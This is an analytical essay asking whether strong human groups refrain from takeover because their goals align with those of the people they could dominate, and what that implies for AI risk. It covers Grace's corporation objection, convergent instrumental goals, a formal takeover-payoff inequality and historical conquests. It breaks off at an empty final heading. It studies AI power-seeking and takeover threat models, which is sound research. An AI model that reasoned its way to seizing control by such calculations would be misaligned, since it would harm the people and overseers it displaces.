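# Do powerful human groups refrain from takeover because their goals are aligned?

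## The argument that shared goals keep powerful groups from taking over

Some organised human groups are far stronger than the people around them. A large state could occupy a small neighbour, and most armies have more weapons than the civilians who pay for them. Yet most strong groups do not seem to be trying to subjugate everyone else. The usual explanations are that they would lose too much by trying or that others would punish them. Another explanation, the alignment hypothesis, is that human groups have similar enough goals, or care about one another enough, that the strong have little to gain from dominating the weak. This hypothesis matters to people who study the risks of artificial intelligence. If it is right, the restraint of strong human groups is weak evidence of how a powerful agent with goals from a different source would behave, such as an AI system whose training gave it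 aims that nobody intended.

Here, a *sub-group* is any organised part of humanity that can act as one, such as a state, an army, a party or a corporation. A social class counts only if some body decides and acts for it. *Takeover* means gaining lasting control over others against their will, whether of one country or of the world. A military coup counts, and so does annexing a province whose people object, but a punitive air raid does not, because the attacker gains no lasting control. *Restraint* means not attempting a takeover, whatever the reason, so a failed attempt is not restraint. A general who finds a coup unthinkable shows restraint, and so does a general who holds back because he expects to be executed.

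### Grace's corporation argument

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raised the puzzle while looking for holes in the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Grace works on such questions at AI Impacts, a research group. As she reconstructs it, the standard argument has three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is economically useful, and training may produce it without anyone meaning to. There are also "coherence arguments", on which a system with some goal-directedness comes under pressure to pursue its goals more consistently.
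2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Useful goals that avoid disaster are hard to find, useful goals that lead to disaster are easy to find, and nobody knows a procedure for giving a powerful system a chosen goal anyway.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control of it from humans. They might do so quickly, through some overwhelming capability, or slowly, by accumulating power and resources.

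Grace then puts "corporation" where the argument had "AI system". Corporations are goal-directed, for the same economic reason. Nobody has a usable description of what humanity wants that a founder could write into a company's charter, and "maximise company revenue", her example of a goal that pays for a while and then harms society, is hardly far-fetched for a firm. A large corporation also has far more intelligence at its disposal than any one person, so power and resources should flow towards it. By the end of the third step, corporations ought to be taking the future away from humanity. (A couple of pieces do not carry over, as Grace admits. Corporations do not come out of machine learning, for one. She thinks these pieces are not essential.)

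Few people accept the conclusion that corporations threaten human survival, though corporations seek power and cause real problems. The argument must therefore fail for corporations, and Grace objects that nothing in the AI version distinguishes the two cases. She suggests that corporations may be less dangerous because they consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. Any of these might explain the difference, but the argument about AI would then need to state it as a condition. The objection shows that the argument is missing a premise, but it does not show that AI is safe. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

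Shared goals are not among her candidates, but she brings them up a little later, when she describes a world much like the present one in which her objection holds. She writes that corporate goals there are clearly not aligned with human goals, but overlap with them enough that many people are glad corporations exist. This overlap explains why people put up with corporations, but does not by itself explain why corporations refrain from taking over.

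The request for an explanation is still unanswered. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 restatement of the case, puts the corporation objection last in a list of seven. Grace and Young (2024) repeat it in nearly the same words in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Neither gives an explanation.

### Governments as the fairer comparison

One reply is that the argument should look at governments rather than corporations, because the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. If the most powerful AI systems are the most dangerous, the most powerful human organisations should be too, and governments have a much less comforting record than corporations. They have built nuclear arsenals that many people regard as a serious threat to humanity, and they have apparently come close to using them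 several times. Some governments have seized enormous power and brought disaster on very large numbers of people.

The two records are also not independent, since corporations may be mild partly because states restrain them. No company keeps nuclear weapons, but no government would let it, and a strong government may well weaken any company that began to look like a rival.

This does not straightforwardly save the argument about AI, because the historical record can support either side. The disasters suggest that the three steps are roughly right about powerful organisations. But no single government has ever held power over everybody or lasted for ever, and humanity has survived, which suggests that something has limited even the strongest organisations. The conclusion also depends on whether the outcome in question is extinction or takeover. Grace and Young note that powerful countries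 arguably control weaker ones but do not wipe them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. They give this as a reason to doubt that superior ability leads to extinction. It is some evidence about extinction but much weaker evidence of restraint, since a colonial power that controls a country for a century without exterminating its people has still taken it over.

Others reject the comparison entirely because they think people cannot combine into a superintelligent corporation. If people could, someone would need to give the corporation good values first.

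### Why many goals seem to favour power

Writers on AI risk commonly hold that a great many goals give an agent a reason to seek control, which is why the restraint of powerful groups needs explaining. Someone who wants the world to go a certain way has a reason to control anything that helps them steer it, which in the limit means every resource. These writers call such aims "convergent instrumental goals" because agents with very different ends would adopt them as means. Grace illustrates the resulting conflict with one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. The two could settle on red cubes, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, they will compete for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI Impacts reproduces, concludes that the first superintelligence would probably have reason to acquire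 resources without limit, and he points out that human beings consist of useful resources. The same reasoning applies to human groups, since a ministry or a general staff also gets more done with more money and fewer people able to refuse it.

The reasoning works best for an agent that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed ranking of outcomes. It is weaker for goals that are easy to satisfy or that concern only the near future. A player who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her should not leave to gather resources for better chess. Grace also doubts that a reason to want power is usually a reason to attempt a takeover. She says control of the universe would help her own search for romance if it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that the idea is laughable. Whether the same holds for an AI system depends on how much easier a takeover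 would be for it, which she treats as an empirical question. The point also applies to sub-groups. A government can leave its neighbour alone because conquest would take too much effort and too many resources, even without shared goals.

### The argument in four premises

The alignment hypothesis offers a way to block the corporate version at its second step. Corporations and governments consist of humans and get their aims from humans, so what they want is nowhere near as bad for everyone else as an empty universe. An AI system might lack that advantage. Written out in full, the argument is:

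1. Some sub-groups could dominate others.
2. They mostly refrain.
3. Their goals largely coincide with the goals of the people they could dominate.
4. That coincidence explains the restraint.

Conclusion: human restraint gives no reassurance about agents with different goals.

The argument includes the first premise because a weak group can't take over, so the fact that it doesn't needs no special explanation. The word "coincide" in the third premise is loose. It could mean that two parties value the same kinds of things, that their goals can both be met, or that they care about each other's welfare, and one of these can be true without the others.

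The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which is a claim about causes. Neighbours may agree about nearly everything and still keep off each other's land because of the police. Suppose that shared goals and fear of retaliation would each be enough, alone, to keep a certain state from invading another. An agent with alien goals but the same fear would then also hold back, so the human record would give some reassurance about such an agent. The argument therefore needs a strong reading of the fourth premise, on which groups this powerful would often have attempted takeover if their goals had *not* coincided with other people's. Constraint explanations, which trace restraint to causes such as deterrence, trade and law, imply instead that restraint would occur even between groups whose goals conflict.

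Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the behaviour of human groups is no evidence that an AI system with different goals would refrain from attempting a takeover. They do not show that it would attempt one.

### Who has held the hypothesis, and who rejects it

Writers mostly raise the alignment hypothesis in passing, as a possible reply. The most direct statements are remarks in online discussions of AI risk. One commenter says that a long history of cooperation has left humans fairly well aligned with one another compared with other species, whereas an AI could be more alien than any animal. Another accepts that a misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to spare humans even a small share of its resources, but thinks most people are at least slightly altruistic, so a few generous members of a tiny ruling group could keep everyone else in comfort. The second remark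 contains the argument's conclusion, but it concerns what rulers would do with total power rather than why groups have refrained from seizing it.

Better-known writers have come close to the third premise without going on to the fourth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes human value systems as "reasonably aligned with each other" in a passage in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*. He limits this to familiar cases and expects the same systems to diverge when someone pursues them to extremes. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point on the same page. He says moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is bad because people fitted all of them to the same everyday examples. Both men are warning about what humans might do with much more power, so neither easily supports the view that human values are the safe case.

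AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, who wrote that two species will come into conflict if they both want something only one can have, such as dominance. His remedy was a single team whose members all care about everyone's well-being, so he relied on mutual concern rather than shared desires to prevent conflict.

The economist Robin Hanson has been the hypothesis's most persistent opponent. In a 2009 blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares choosing what robots to live with to choosing immigrants. One would mainly want productive partners who are law-abiding enough to keep the peace. For a later era in which robots far surpass people, he compares it to choosing a country to retire in, in a passage that Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* reprints. A retiree has few skills to offer and mostly needs the locals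 to respect property rights. In Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that people's obsession with how far "their" values differ from "ours" distracts them from worrying effectively. He would rather the two sides live intermingled, under the same or similar institutions. A speaker in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* also credits norms and laws, rather than common values, with keeping the peace.

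Hanson's comparisons assume that the stronger party keeps obeying the law, which is much of what is in dispute. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* grants his point for cases where each person merely wants the same good for himself. It replies that people who worry about AI want something stronger, an AI that wants humans to have what is good for *them*, which in principle would be better than trading with an AI that has other values. This supports aiming for shared goals, but it leaves open whether they are what keeps human groups peaceful now.

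The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* rejects this argument most explicitly. It mainly argues that parties with misaligned goals, including human sub-groups, have frequently settled into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. Criminal organisations and competing companies mostly look for new markets or divide up the existing ones, because a campaign of destruction gets harder as the victims adapt and retaliate. The essay extends this pattern to AI, so it treats as reassuring the same record that the alignment hypothesis would set aside. But it judges outcomes by whether they are catastrophic, and it accepts that an AI might "farm" humans in a way that left them better off, which would be a takeover if the humans objected.

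AI Impacts has published objections that support opposite views of whether human goals are aligned. A June 2024 version of its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes the key counterargument that humans already coordinate despite having very different goals, some of them bad. Two months later, Grace and Young suggested, in response to a different argument, that human values "might be reasonably similar". The alignment hypothesis requires both that human values are similar and that coordination depends on this similarity.

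Some forecasters doubt that people would refrain from taking over if they had a good enough opportunity. Team members at the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, put the chance that the chief executive of an AI company uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that no AI takes over first. These are guesses, but even 2% is too high if ordinary human goals reliably prevent such attempts.

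## What it means for two groups to be aligned

People use the word "aligned" for at least four different relations between groups, and they seldom say which one they mean:

- Two groups have *value similarity* if they rank the same kinds of things as important, though each may want those things only for itself.
- They have *goal compatibility* if the goals of both can be satisfied together with the resources there are.
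- They have *concern for others* if each gives the other's welfare some weight for its own sake.
- Incentives keep their behaviour in line if each acts roughly as the other would like because acting otherwise would cost it too much.

For the alignment hypothesis to hold, alignment must restrain a strong group even when nobody could punish it. Goal compatibility could do this, because the group would have little to gain from control. Concern for others could too, because the group would mind the harm it did. Value similarity alone can't restrain a group, and it sometimes gives two groups more to fight over. Incentives also restrain people, but they are a constraint explanation, which competes with the alignment hypothesis.

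### Similar values

In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Immanuel Kant recounts a promise that Francis I of France supposedly made to the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Each ruler wanted Milan for himself. Kant was arguing against people who thought the desire for happiness could be a universal moral law because everyone has it. He replied that each person wants his *own* happiness. One person's private aims may happen to fit with another's, but nothing guarantees this, and a rule telling everybody to follow such aims would produce conflict.

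Francis I and Charles V had similar values in that both wanted to rule Milan. Only one of them could have it, so this similarity made their goals incompatible. If Francis had cared only about hunting in his own forests, his values would have been less like Charles's, but the two would have had much less reason to fight.

Similar goals do bring people together when those goals don't refer to the person who holds them. Two people who both want everything to be red can work together. Each ruler wanted Milan for himself, so they didn't really want the same outcome. In a 2025 essay about when AI systems would seek power, Joe Carlsmith gives a more extreme example, in which copies of a single AI system might each want long-term power for that one copy. He compares them to clones of a psychopathic egoist, who would be rivals even though their values matched in every respect.

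Security is the case that matters most for states. Suppose a line of hills lies between two countries, and whoever holds the hills can shell the other side. If both governments put the safety of their own people first, each wants the hills and becomes less safe if the other gets them. If both governments wanted *everyone* to be safe, neither would mind much who held the hills so long as nobody fired from them, and they might agree to leave them empty. (They could still quarrel over whether the other side would keep the agreement, but that is a dispute about trust.) A survey finding that both countries rank security first is consistent with either situation, so it supports the hypothesis less than it appears to.

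### Compatible goals

Two groups can have compatible goals without sharing values or caring about each other. For example, a fishing people on a remote island and a cattle-raising people far inland on another continent might have different religions and different ideas of a good life, and neither might care what happens to the other. Neither would have any reason to attempt a takeover, because nothing either group wants depends on what the other has.

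The lack of a border between the two groups complicates this case. The inland people might want to rule the island but be put off by the voyage, in which case a constraint explains why they refrain. The test is whether they would try to take over the island if the voyage were no obstacle. If they still wouldn't, their goals are compatible with the islanders'; otherwise, only the sea was protecting the island.

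Compatibility also depends on the resources available, as with Grace's red things and cubes. Suppose, for illustration, that painting everything takes 60 units of energy and cutting everything into cubes takes another 60. If there are 150 units, the painter and the cube-maker can both finish, but if there are only 100, at most one can, though neither goal has changed. They may start competing even when there is enough for both. If there are 150 units and the painter suspects her job could take 100, she has a reason to secure 100 now, which leaves too little for the cubes.

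Whether two groups' goals are compatible also depends on how hard they pursue them. Grace points out that no physical system can always take the action that scores best on one fixed measure, because the computation is intractable. She uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without always taking the best action, and she thinks humans are pseudo-agents at best. A painter who stops after a good day's work leaves plenty of energy for the cube-maker. Human groups might have compatible goals partly because they pursue many of them half-heartedly.

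Goal compatibility can therefore support the claim that coinciding goals explain restraint, but it makes it harder to argue that AI systems won't show the same restraint. The fishermen and the cattle-raisers live in peace despite their different goals, so having different goals is not enough to make a group dangerous. Someone who explains human restraint by compatibility, but denies that the human record applies to AI, also has to claim that an AI system's goals would be less compatible with human goals than human goals are with one another. One argument for this claim is that many goals favour acquiring resources. But that argument applies to human goals too, so we would still need to explain why people have not already run into the same conflict.

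### Concern for others

A group that cares about the people it could dominate has a reason to hold back even when it would gain from dominating them. In the rest of this report, α is the weight a group puts on other people's welfare relative to its own. A group with α = 0 is indifferent to other people, and a group with α = 1 minds a loss to them as much as an equal loss to itself. If α is negative, the group enjoys their losses.

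For two groups to be aligned, the members of each have to care about the members of the other. The philosopher David Hume, in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, grants that people are generous, but says that their generosity suits them for large societies hardly better than selfishness does, because each person loves himself more than any other single person, and loves his relations and acquaintances more than strangers. People's passions therefore conflict, and so do their actions. The same happens between nations. Ministers who care deeply about their countrymen and not at all about foreigners may be readier to seize a neighbour's farmland than ministers who care about nobody, because they want their own people to eat better.

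Hume adds that these opposed passions would do little damage if nature provided enough of what people want. On his account, conflict comes from limited concern for others combined with scarce goods. More concern or more goods would reduce it, so a society might be peaceful because its people are generous or because they have enough to eat, and an observer who saw only the peace could not tell which.

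### Behaviour kept in line by incentives

In one common sense of the word, a would-be thief is "aligned" with a shopkeeper if he pays for his bread because there is a policeman outside. Grace says that human society relies heavily on such incentives, and that particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests. She describes a range of values that incentives can bring close enough to typical human values in practice. This range is arguably wider than the range humans have, so it could include the values of some AI systems. She expects it to be narrower for more capable creatures, but still of some size.

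Carlsmith describes everyday alignment as a mixture of "motivation control", which means shaping what an agent wants, and "option control", which means shaping what it can do and what happens to it if it tries. Societies prevent crime by making it difficult and unlikely to succeed, and also by teaching children that it is wrong. Nobody requires a neighbour to be trustworthy with unlimited power, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone would meet that standard. If he is right, people's ordinary good behaviour is poor evidence of what they would do without police.

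A defender of the hypothesis might answer that incentives rest on shared goals. Police officers and judges punish theft because they and most other people want it punished. Even if the enforcers share this goal with one another and with the victims, the thief need not share it. A thief with very strange values would face the same threat of punishment, and so would an AI system, as long as the police were stronger than it.

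### When an attempt pays

A simple inequality shows how these kinds of alignment differ in their effects. A group that weighs up costs and benefits will attempt a takeover if

pG − (1 − p)F − C > αpL

In this takeover condition, p is the chance of success and G is what the group would gain over the status quo if it succeeded. F is what it would lose if it failed, and C is what it would lose by trying, whatever the outcome. L is the loss to other people if the attempt succeeds, and α is the weight the group puts on their welfare. The left side is what a purely selfish group would expect to gain, and the right side is the expected harm to others multiplied by α.

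The inequality comes from adding up the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With probability p, the group gains G but counts the harm as a loss of αL, for a net gain of G − αL. With probability 1 − p, it loses F. It also loses C in both cases. The expected total is p(G − αL) − (1 − p)F − C, and the attempt is worthwhile if this is above zero. Moving the α term to the other side gives the inequality.

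Suppose that G = 100, F = 200, C = 10 and L = 300, so that others lose three times what the group would gain. If the chance of success is 0.5, the left side is 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. Even a selfish group (α = 0) would expect to lose by attempting a takeover, so it refrains. If the chance of success is 0.95, the left side is 95 − 10 − 10 = 75 and the right side is 285α. A selfish group would then attempt a takeover, and only a group with α above about 0.26 would refrain.

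| Chance of success, p | Expected selfish gain (left side) | Smallest α that restrains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −60 | −0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 75 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 90 | 0.30 |

At even odds, shown in the first row, a group would have to take pleasure in other people's losses, at a rate of 0.4, to find the attempt worthwhile. So when a group refrains at even odds, an observer can conclude only that it isn't extremely spiteful. It could be kind, indifferent or mildly malicious. When the chance of success is below 0.7, refraining doesn't show whether a group with these stakes cares about anyone else.

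A group's motives are hard to infer in the same way when an attempt would require it to give up a lot. If the attempt at p = 0.95 required giving up 85 instead of 10, the left side would be zero and a selfish group would have no reason to try. Restraint is therefore evidence of concern for the other group only when an attempt would be likely to succeed and require giving up little. The chance of success that matters is the one the group believes it has. A general staff that wrongly rates its chances at one half will not attempt a takeover, whatever its values, and a historian who knows it would have won may mistake its caution for goodwill.

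Even when a takeover would be easy and likely to succeed, a group may refrain because its goals are compatible with the other group's, and this can look like concern. If the group already has most of what it wants, so that G is 20 rather than 100, then at p = 0.95 the left side is 19 − 10 − 10 = −1, and the group refrains even if it has no concern for anybody. Goal compatibility enters the condition by making G small, while incentives work mainly through p, F and C. Trade also lowers G, because a group that profits from its neighbour has more to lose by changing the status quo, so a small G doesn't prove that goals are compatible. Value similarity has no fixed place in the condition and can even raise G, as when two rulers both covet Milan.

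Carlsmith's essay contains much the same calculation in words. He describes an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under another name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present job and salary, wants the money on those terms, dreads getting caught, and dislikes lying and stealing. Like Grace, Carlsmith doubts that having *some* reason to want power is enough to show that someone would try to take it, and he complains that writers on AI risk often show only that such a reason exists.

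Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similarly cautious view through a more formal argument. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may predict little, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its final goals. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), gives the cost of taking over the world violently as his main reason for worrying less about AI takeover than most effective altruists do.

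The employee's dislike of lying and stealing doesn't fit neatly into the takeover condition. It isn't the concern that α measures, because it needn't grow with the harm to others. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd may refuse just as firmly whether the crowd is large or small. Such reluctance fits better in C, as a cost of trying. But most of the things in C, such as fuel and casualties, would also deter an agent with alien goals, whereas an AI system might not share the soldier's scruple. If scruples like this were what restrained human groups, their restraint would give little reassurance about AI, even if their goals were thoroughly opposed. The alignment hypothesis would then be right that human restraint gives little reassurance about AI, even though aligned goals didn't cause that restraint.

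Concern can even favour a takeover, because a group acts on the harm it *believes* it would do. Suppose a government is sure that its rule would benefit a neighbouring people by 100, so it takes L to be −100. Let α be 0.5 and p be 0.65. The left side is 65 − 70 − 10 = −15, so a selfish government would not invade. The right side is 0.5 × 0.65 × (−100) = −32.5, which is lower, so the well-meaning government invades. The neighbours may disagree that they benefit. Concern therefore restrains a group only if the group also has a fairly accurate idea of what the other people want.

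The condition counts harm to others only when the attempt succeeds, but failed coups and lost wars also kill people, and a caring group would mind those deaths too. It also treats the group as a single decision-maker, although the officers who would have to carry out a coup may each have their own values of p and F.

Much writing on AI risk assumes a decisive advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate completely with little risk. In that case p is close to 1 and F hardly matters. Carlsmith adds that a system with many routes to power could probably find one that didn't violate its scruples, so C would shrink too. The condition then reduces to G > αL, so the group attempts a takeover unless α, its concern for others, is at least G/L, which is one third with the numbers above. Almost no human group has faced a choice this simple on a world scale, though some have come close to it against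 a single weak neighbour.

### Measuring misalignment in a population

The takeover condition concerns one group and the people it might dominate. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) try to measure how misaligned a whole population is, whether its members are people, AI systems or both. They adapted a model of how much a population disagrees about a controversial topic, replacing opinions with goals. They start from the observation that humans often conflict with one another, which counts against the idea that human goals largely coincide.

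In their model each agent holds at most one goal in each "problem area", such as grocery shopping. Every pair of goals has a conflict value c between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the two are incompatible. A goal never conflicts with itself, and an agent with no goal in an area conflicts with nobody there. Misalignment in one area is the chance that two different agents, picked at random, hold incompatible goals. If all the goals exclude one another, this is

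Σ 2nᵢnⱼ / n(n − 1)

where n is the number of agents, nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers holding goals i and j, and the sum runs over every pair of different goals. In a large population split evenly among k such goals, the score approaches (k − 1)/k. Two equal camps give about 0.5, and four give about 0.75.

Agents also care more about some areas than others, so the full version gives each agent a weight w between 0 and 1 for each area. It multiplies each pair's conflict c by √(w₁w₂), the geometric mean of their two weights, so even complete disagreement adds little to the average if one of the two agents hardly cares about the area. It averages over all pairs in an area, and then over all areas.

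Kierans and colleagues give an example with three agents: a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. In grocery shopping, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit and the system tries to maximise the value of each order. They set every conflict here at 0.1, which gives a misalignment score of 0.09. In household goods, the customer is trying to avoid impulse buying, so they set the conflict with the system at 0.9 and with the retailer at 0.5, and the score rises to 0.42. The average over both areas is 0.26. The conflict values and weights are assumed, so the example illustrates the arithmetic without measuring how misaligned real shoppers and shops are. It also shows that two parties can be close in one area and far apart in another, as when two states cooperate against a disease while disputing ownership of an island.

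The model's definition of conflict is close to goal incompatibility, so it should be able to handle the two rulers. But the result depends on how their goals are written down. If both have the goal "possess Milan", misalignment is 0, because a goal can't conflict with itself. If one has the goal "Francis possesses Milan" and the other "Charles possesses Milan", c is 1, and at full weight misalignment is also 1, the highest possible score. The formula doesn't determine which description is right, so whoever applies it must already have separated value similarity from goal compatibility.

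The example of red things and cubes shows another problem. The modeller fixes the conflict value, c, beforehand, but whether painting and cutting conflict depends on how much energy there is. The same two goals would need a c of 0 if energy were plentiful and near 1 if it were scarce. The preprint *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) acknowledges in an appendix that its model doesn't follow changes over time, though one could repeat the calculation at later dates. The model also leaves out the ways two goals might help each other, which is much of what trade involves.

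The score also leaves out α and the chance that an attempt would succeed, so it can't predict restraint. The appendix lists two further assumptions that matter for takeover. The first is that conflict is symmetric. A factory upstream may ruin a fishery without the fishery hindering the factory, but the model gives the pair one conflict value, even though only the fishermen have a reason to want control of the other side. The second is that every agent is equally likely to be picked, regardless of hierarchy or power. If 990 people in a population of 1,000 hold one goal at full weight and the other 10 hold an opposing goal just as strongly, misalignment is about 0.02. It would still be about 0.02 if those 10 people commanded the only army.

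## Which groups could have dominated others, and what they did

The argument's first two premises are the historical claims that some sub-groups could dominate others and that those sub-groups mostly refrain. The most useful test cases are those where one side had a large advantage, so that p in the takeover condition was high and that side would have lost little by trying.

### The American nuclear monopoly

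Only the United States had atomic weapons between the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 and the first Soviet test in August 1949. Its arsenal was small, so it may not have been able to rule the world in those four years even if it had wanted to. It had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in the middle of 1948. It stored them in pieces, and a crew of 39 needed about two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them. The American armed forces had also shrunk from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million, while large Soviet forces remained in central Europe.

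In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of the air force's plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. They did not expect a surrender, and they thought Soviet troops would still be able to advance into Western Europe and the Middle East. If they were right, the American atomic monopoly fell well short of a decisive advantage over the Soviet Union and gave the United States no way to govern the survivors.

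Some people wanted to use the monopoly anyway. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued for several years that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war, and if necessary fight one, to make it accept international control of atomic energy. He feared a much worse war later, and this concern for humanity led him to favour something close to a takeover.

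The US government's own proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have placed dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs in the meantime.

The clearest official reasons for rejecting a preventive war date from just after the monopoly ended. NSC-68, a policy paper written for President Truman in April 1950, advised against a surprise attack. It estimated that atomic strikes alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. It also said that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. In September Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. That month the air force suspended the head of its Air War College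 after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

The paper therefore gives both a practical and a moral reason for restraint, and either might have been enough. It doesn't show what Truman's advisers would have recommended if they had expected an easy victory.

Japan is a better test, because the United States had already won there. It had complete control of the country from September 1945 and gave up most of that control in 1952. It had also granted independence to the Philippines, its largest colony, in 1946. Doubt about success can't explain either decision. But the Americans wanted willing allies against the Soviet Union, and they kept Okinawa until 1972 and military bases in both countries, so they lost less by giving up control than it might seem. These cases support the second premise, but they don't show that the Americans gave up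 control because they cared about the Japanese or the Filipinos.

### The Spanish in Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Aztec Empire had several million people. His advantages were steel weapons, horses, gunpowder and, above all, the many peoples who hated Aztec rule. Even so, the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. When he took the city a year later, smallpox had killed much of its population and tens of thousands of local allies were fighting beside him. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, just after the Incas had fought a civil war over the succession. Pizarro's men killed thousands of the emperor's unarmed or lightly armed attendants in an afternoon without losing anyone.

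Neither man could have known that he would win, and failure would probably have meant death. These cases show that people sometimes attempt a takeover even when p is modest and F is very large. But the conquistadors weren't representative of Spaniards, because they had volunteered to cross an ocean and gamble on getting rich. The status quo was also worth little to Cortés, who had sailed against the orders of the governor of Cuba and could have faced prison if he went home empty-handed.

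The Spaniards were frank about their motives. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, wrote that they had come to serve God and the king, to bring light to people in darkness, and to get rich. Pizarro accepted a room full of gold as Atahualpa's ransom and then had him killed. Spanish commanders were supposed to read aloud a document called the *Requerimiento*, and they often read it in Spanish to people who spoke none. It called on the listeners to submit to the Church and the Crown, and threatened them with war and slavery if they refused. Some Spaniards doubtless believed that conversion was worth any amount of suffering, so to them L was negative and concern for the victims was a reason to conquer them.

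Other Spaniards objected. Charles V, the emperor who had wanted Milan, approved laws in 1542 to limit the settlers' power over Indigenous people. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the laws, and Charles withdrew some of the most important provisions. In 1550 he ordered a halt to new conquests while scholars debated whether they were just. Some Spaniards had real concern for the conquered, but it was strongest among priests and officials who didn't live off Indigenous people's labour. Charles also had a selfish reason to act, since he didn't want the settlers to become too powerful to govern.

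### The Māori conquest of the Moriori

In November and December 1835, about 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed from New Zealand to the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to the east. About 1,700 Moriori lived there. The two peoples shared Polynesian ancestors, but the Moriori had been isolated for centuries and followed a law against killing one another in fights. The newcomers had guns and long experience of war. At a council, some of the younger Moriori wanted to resist because they outnumbered the newcomers, but the elders held to the law.

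The invaders killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 were left, after nearly three decades of forced labour, disease and despair.

This is about as close to a decisive advantage as any human group has had over another. The attackers ran little risk, and no outside power was going to punish them. Their motives are fairly clear. Other tribes with muskets had been driving people off their land in New Zealand, and these two tribes wanted somewhere safer to live. One of the attackers explained years later that they had taken possession of the islands, and killed people, in accordance with their custom. They seem to have given almost no weight to Moriori welfare. They may not even have needed the islands to themselves, since the islands cover more than 900 square kilometres and had previously fed about 2,000 people.

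The Māori's treatment of the Moriori roughly fits the alignment hypothesis, which implies that a much stronger group will dominate a weaker one if it doesn't share the weaker group's goals. But the case makes the third premise, that human goals largely coincide, harder to believe. The two peoples had common ancestors and had been separated for only a few centuries, yet the Māori did not have enough regard for the Moriori to leave them free.

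### European empires

By the end of the nineteenth century, European armies had far better weapons than most African armies. At Omdurman in Sudan, in 1898, a British and Egyptian army killed more than 10,000 Sudanese in a morning and lost about 50 men. European governments used this advantage to take nearly all of Africa in about thirty years. Ethiopia kept its independence because its army beat the Italians at Adwa in 1896.

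The conquerors varied in how they behaved after taking power. Leopold II of Belgium, who personally owned the Congo from 1885 to 1908, was among the worst. He had publicly claimed that his purpose there was humanitarian, but his agents took hostages and mutilated people to enforce rubber quotas. British and American campaigners publicised the abuses until the Belgian state took the colony from him, which reduced the cruelty but left Belgium in control. People who had never met a Congolese villager cared enough to campaign, but very few of them asked for Congolese independence.

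Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that European governments denied non-European peoples any sovereignty but respected each other's colonial borders, and did not go to war with each other over colonies between 1815 and 1914. Portugal was a weak country with large African territories, but neither Britain nor Germany seized them. Instead, the two secretly agreed in 1898 on how they would divide the territories if Portugal ever gave them up.

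A bargain among thieves, as Goettlich's title suggests, explains why Europeans spared each other more easily than the alignment hypothesis does. Each government respected the others' gains so that they would respect its own. A shared religion and way of life wouldn't explain why Europeans fought each other so often in Europe. The bargain also excluded the colonised peoples, who had no empires to offer in exchange. When war came in 1914, the Allies took Germany's colonies.

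### Conquest since 1945

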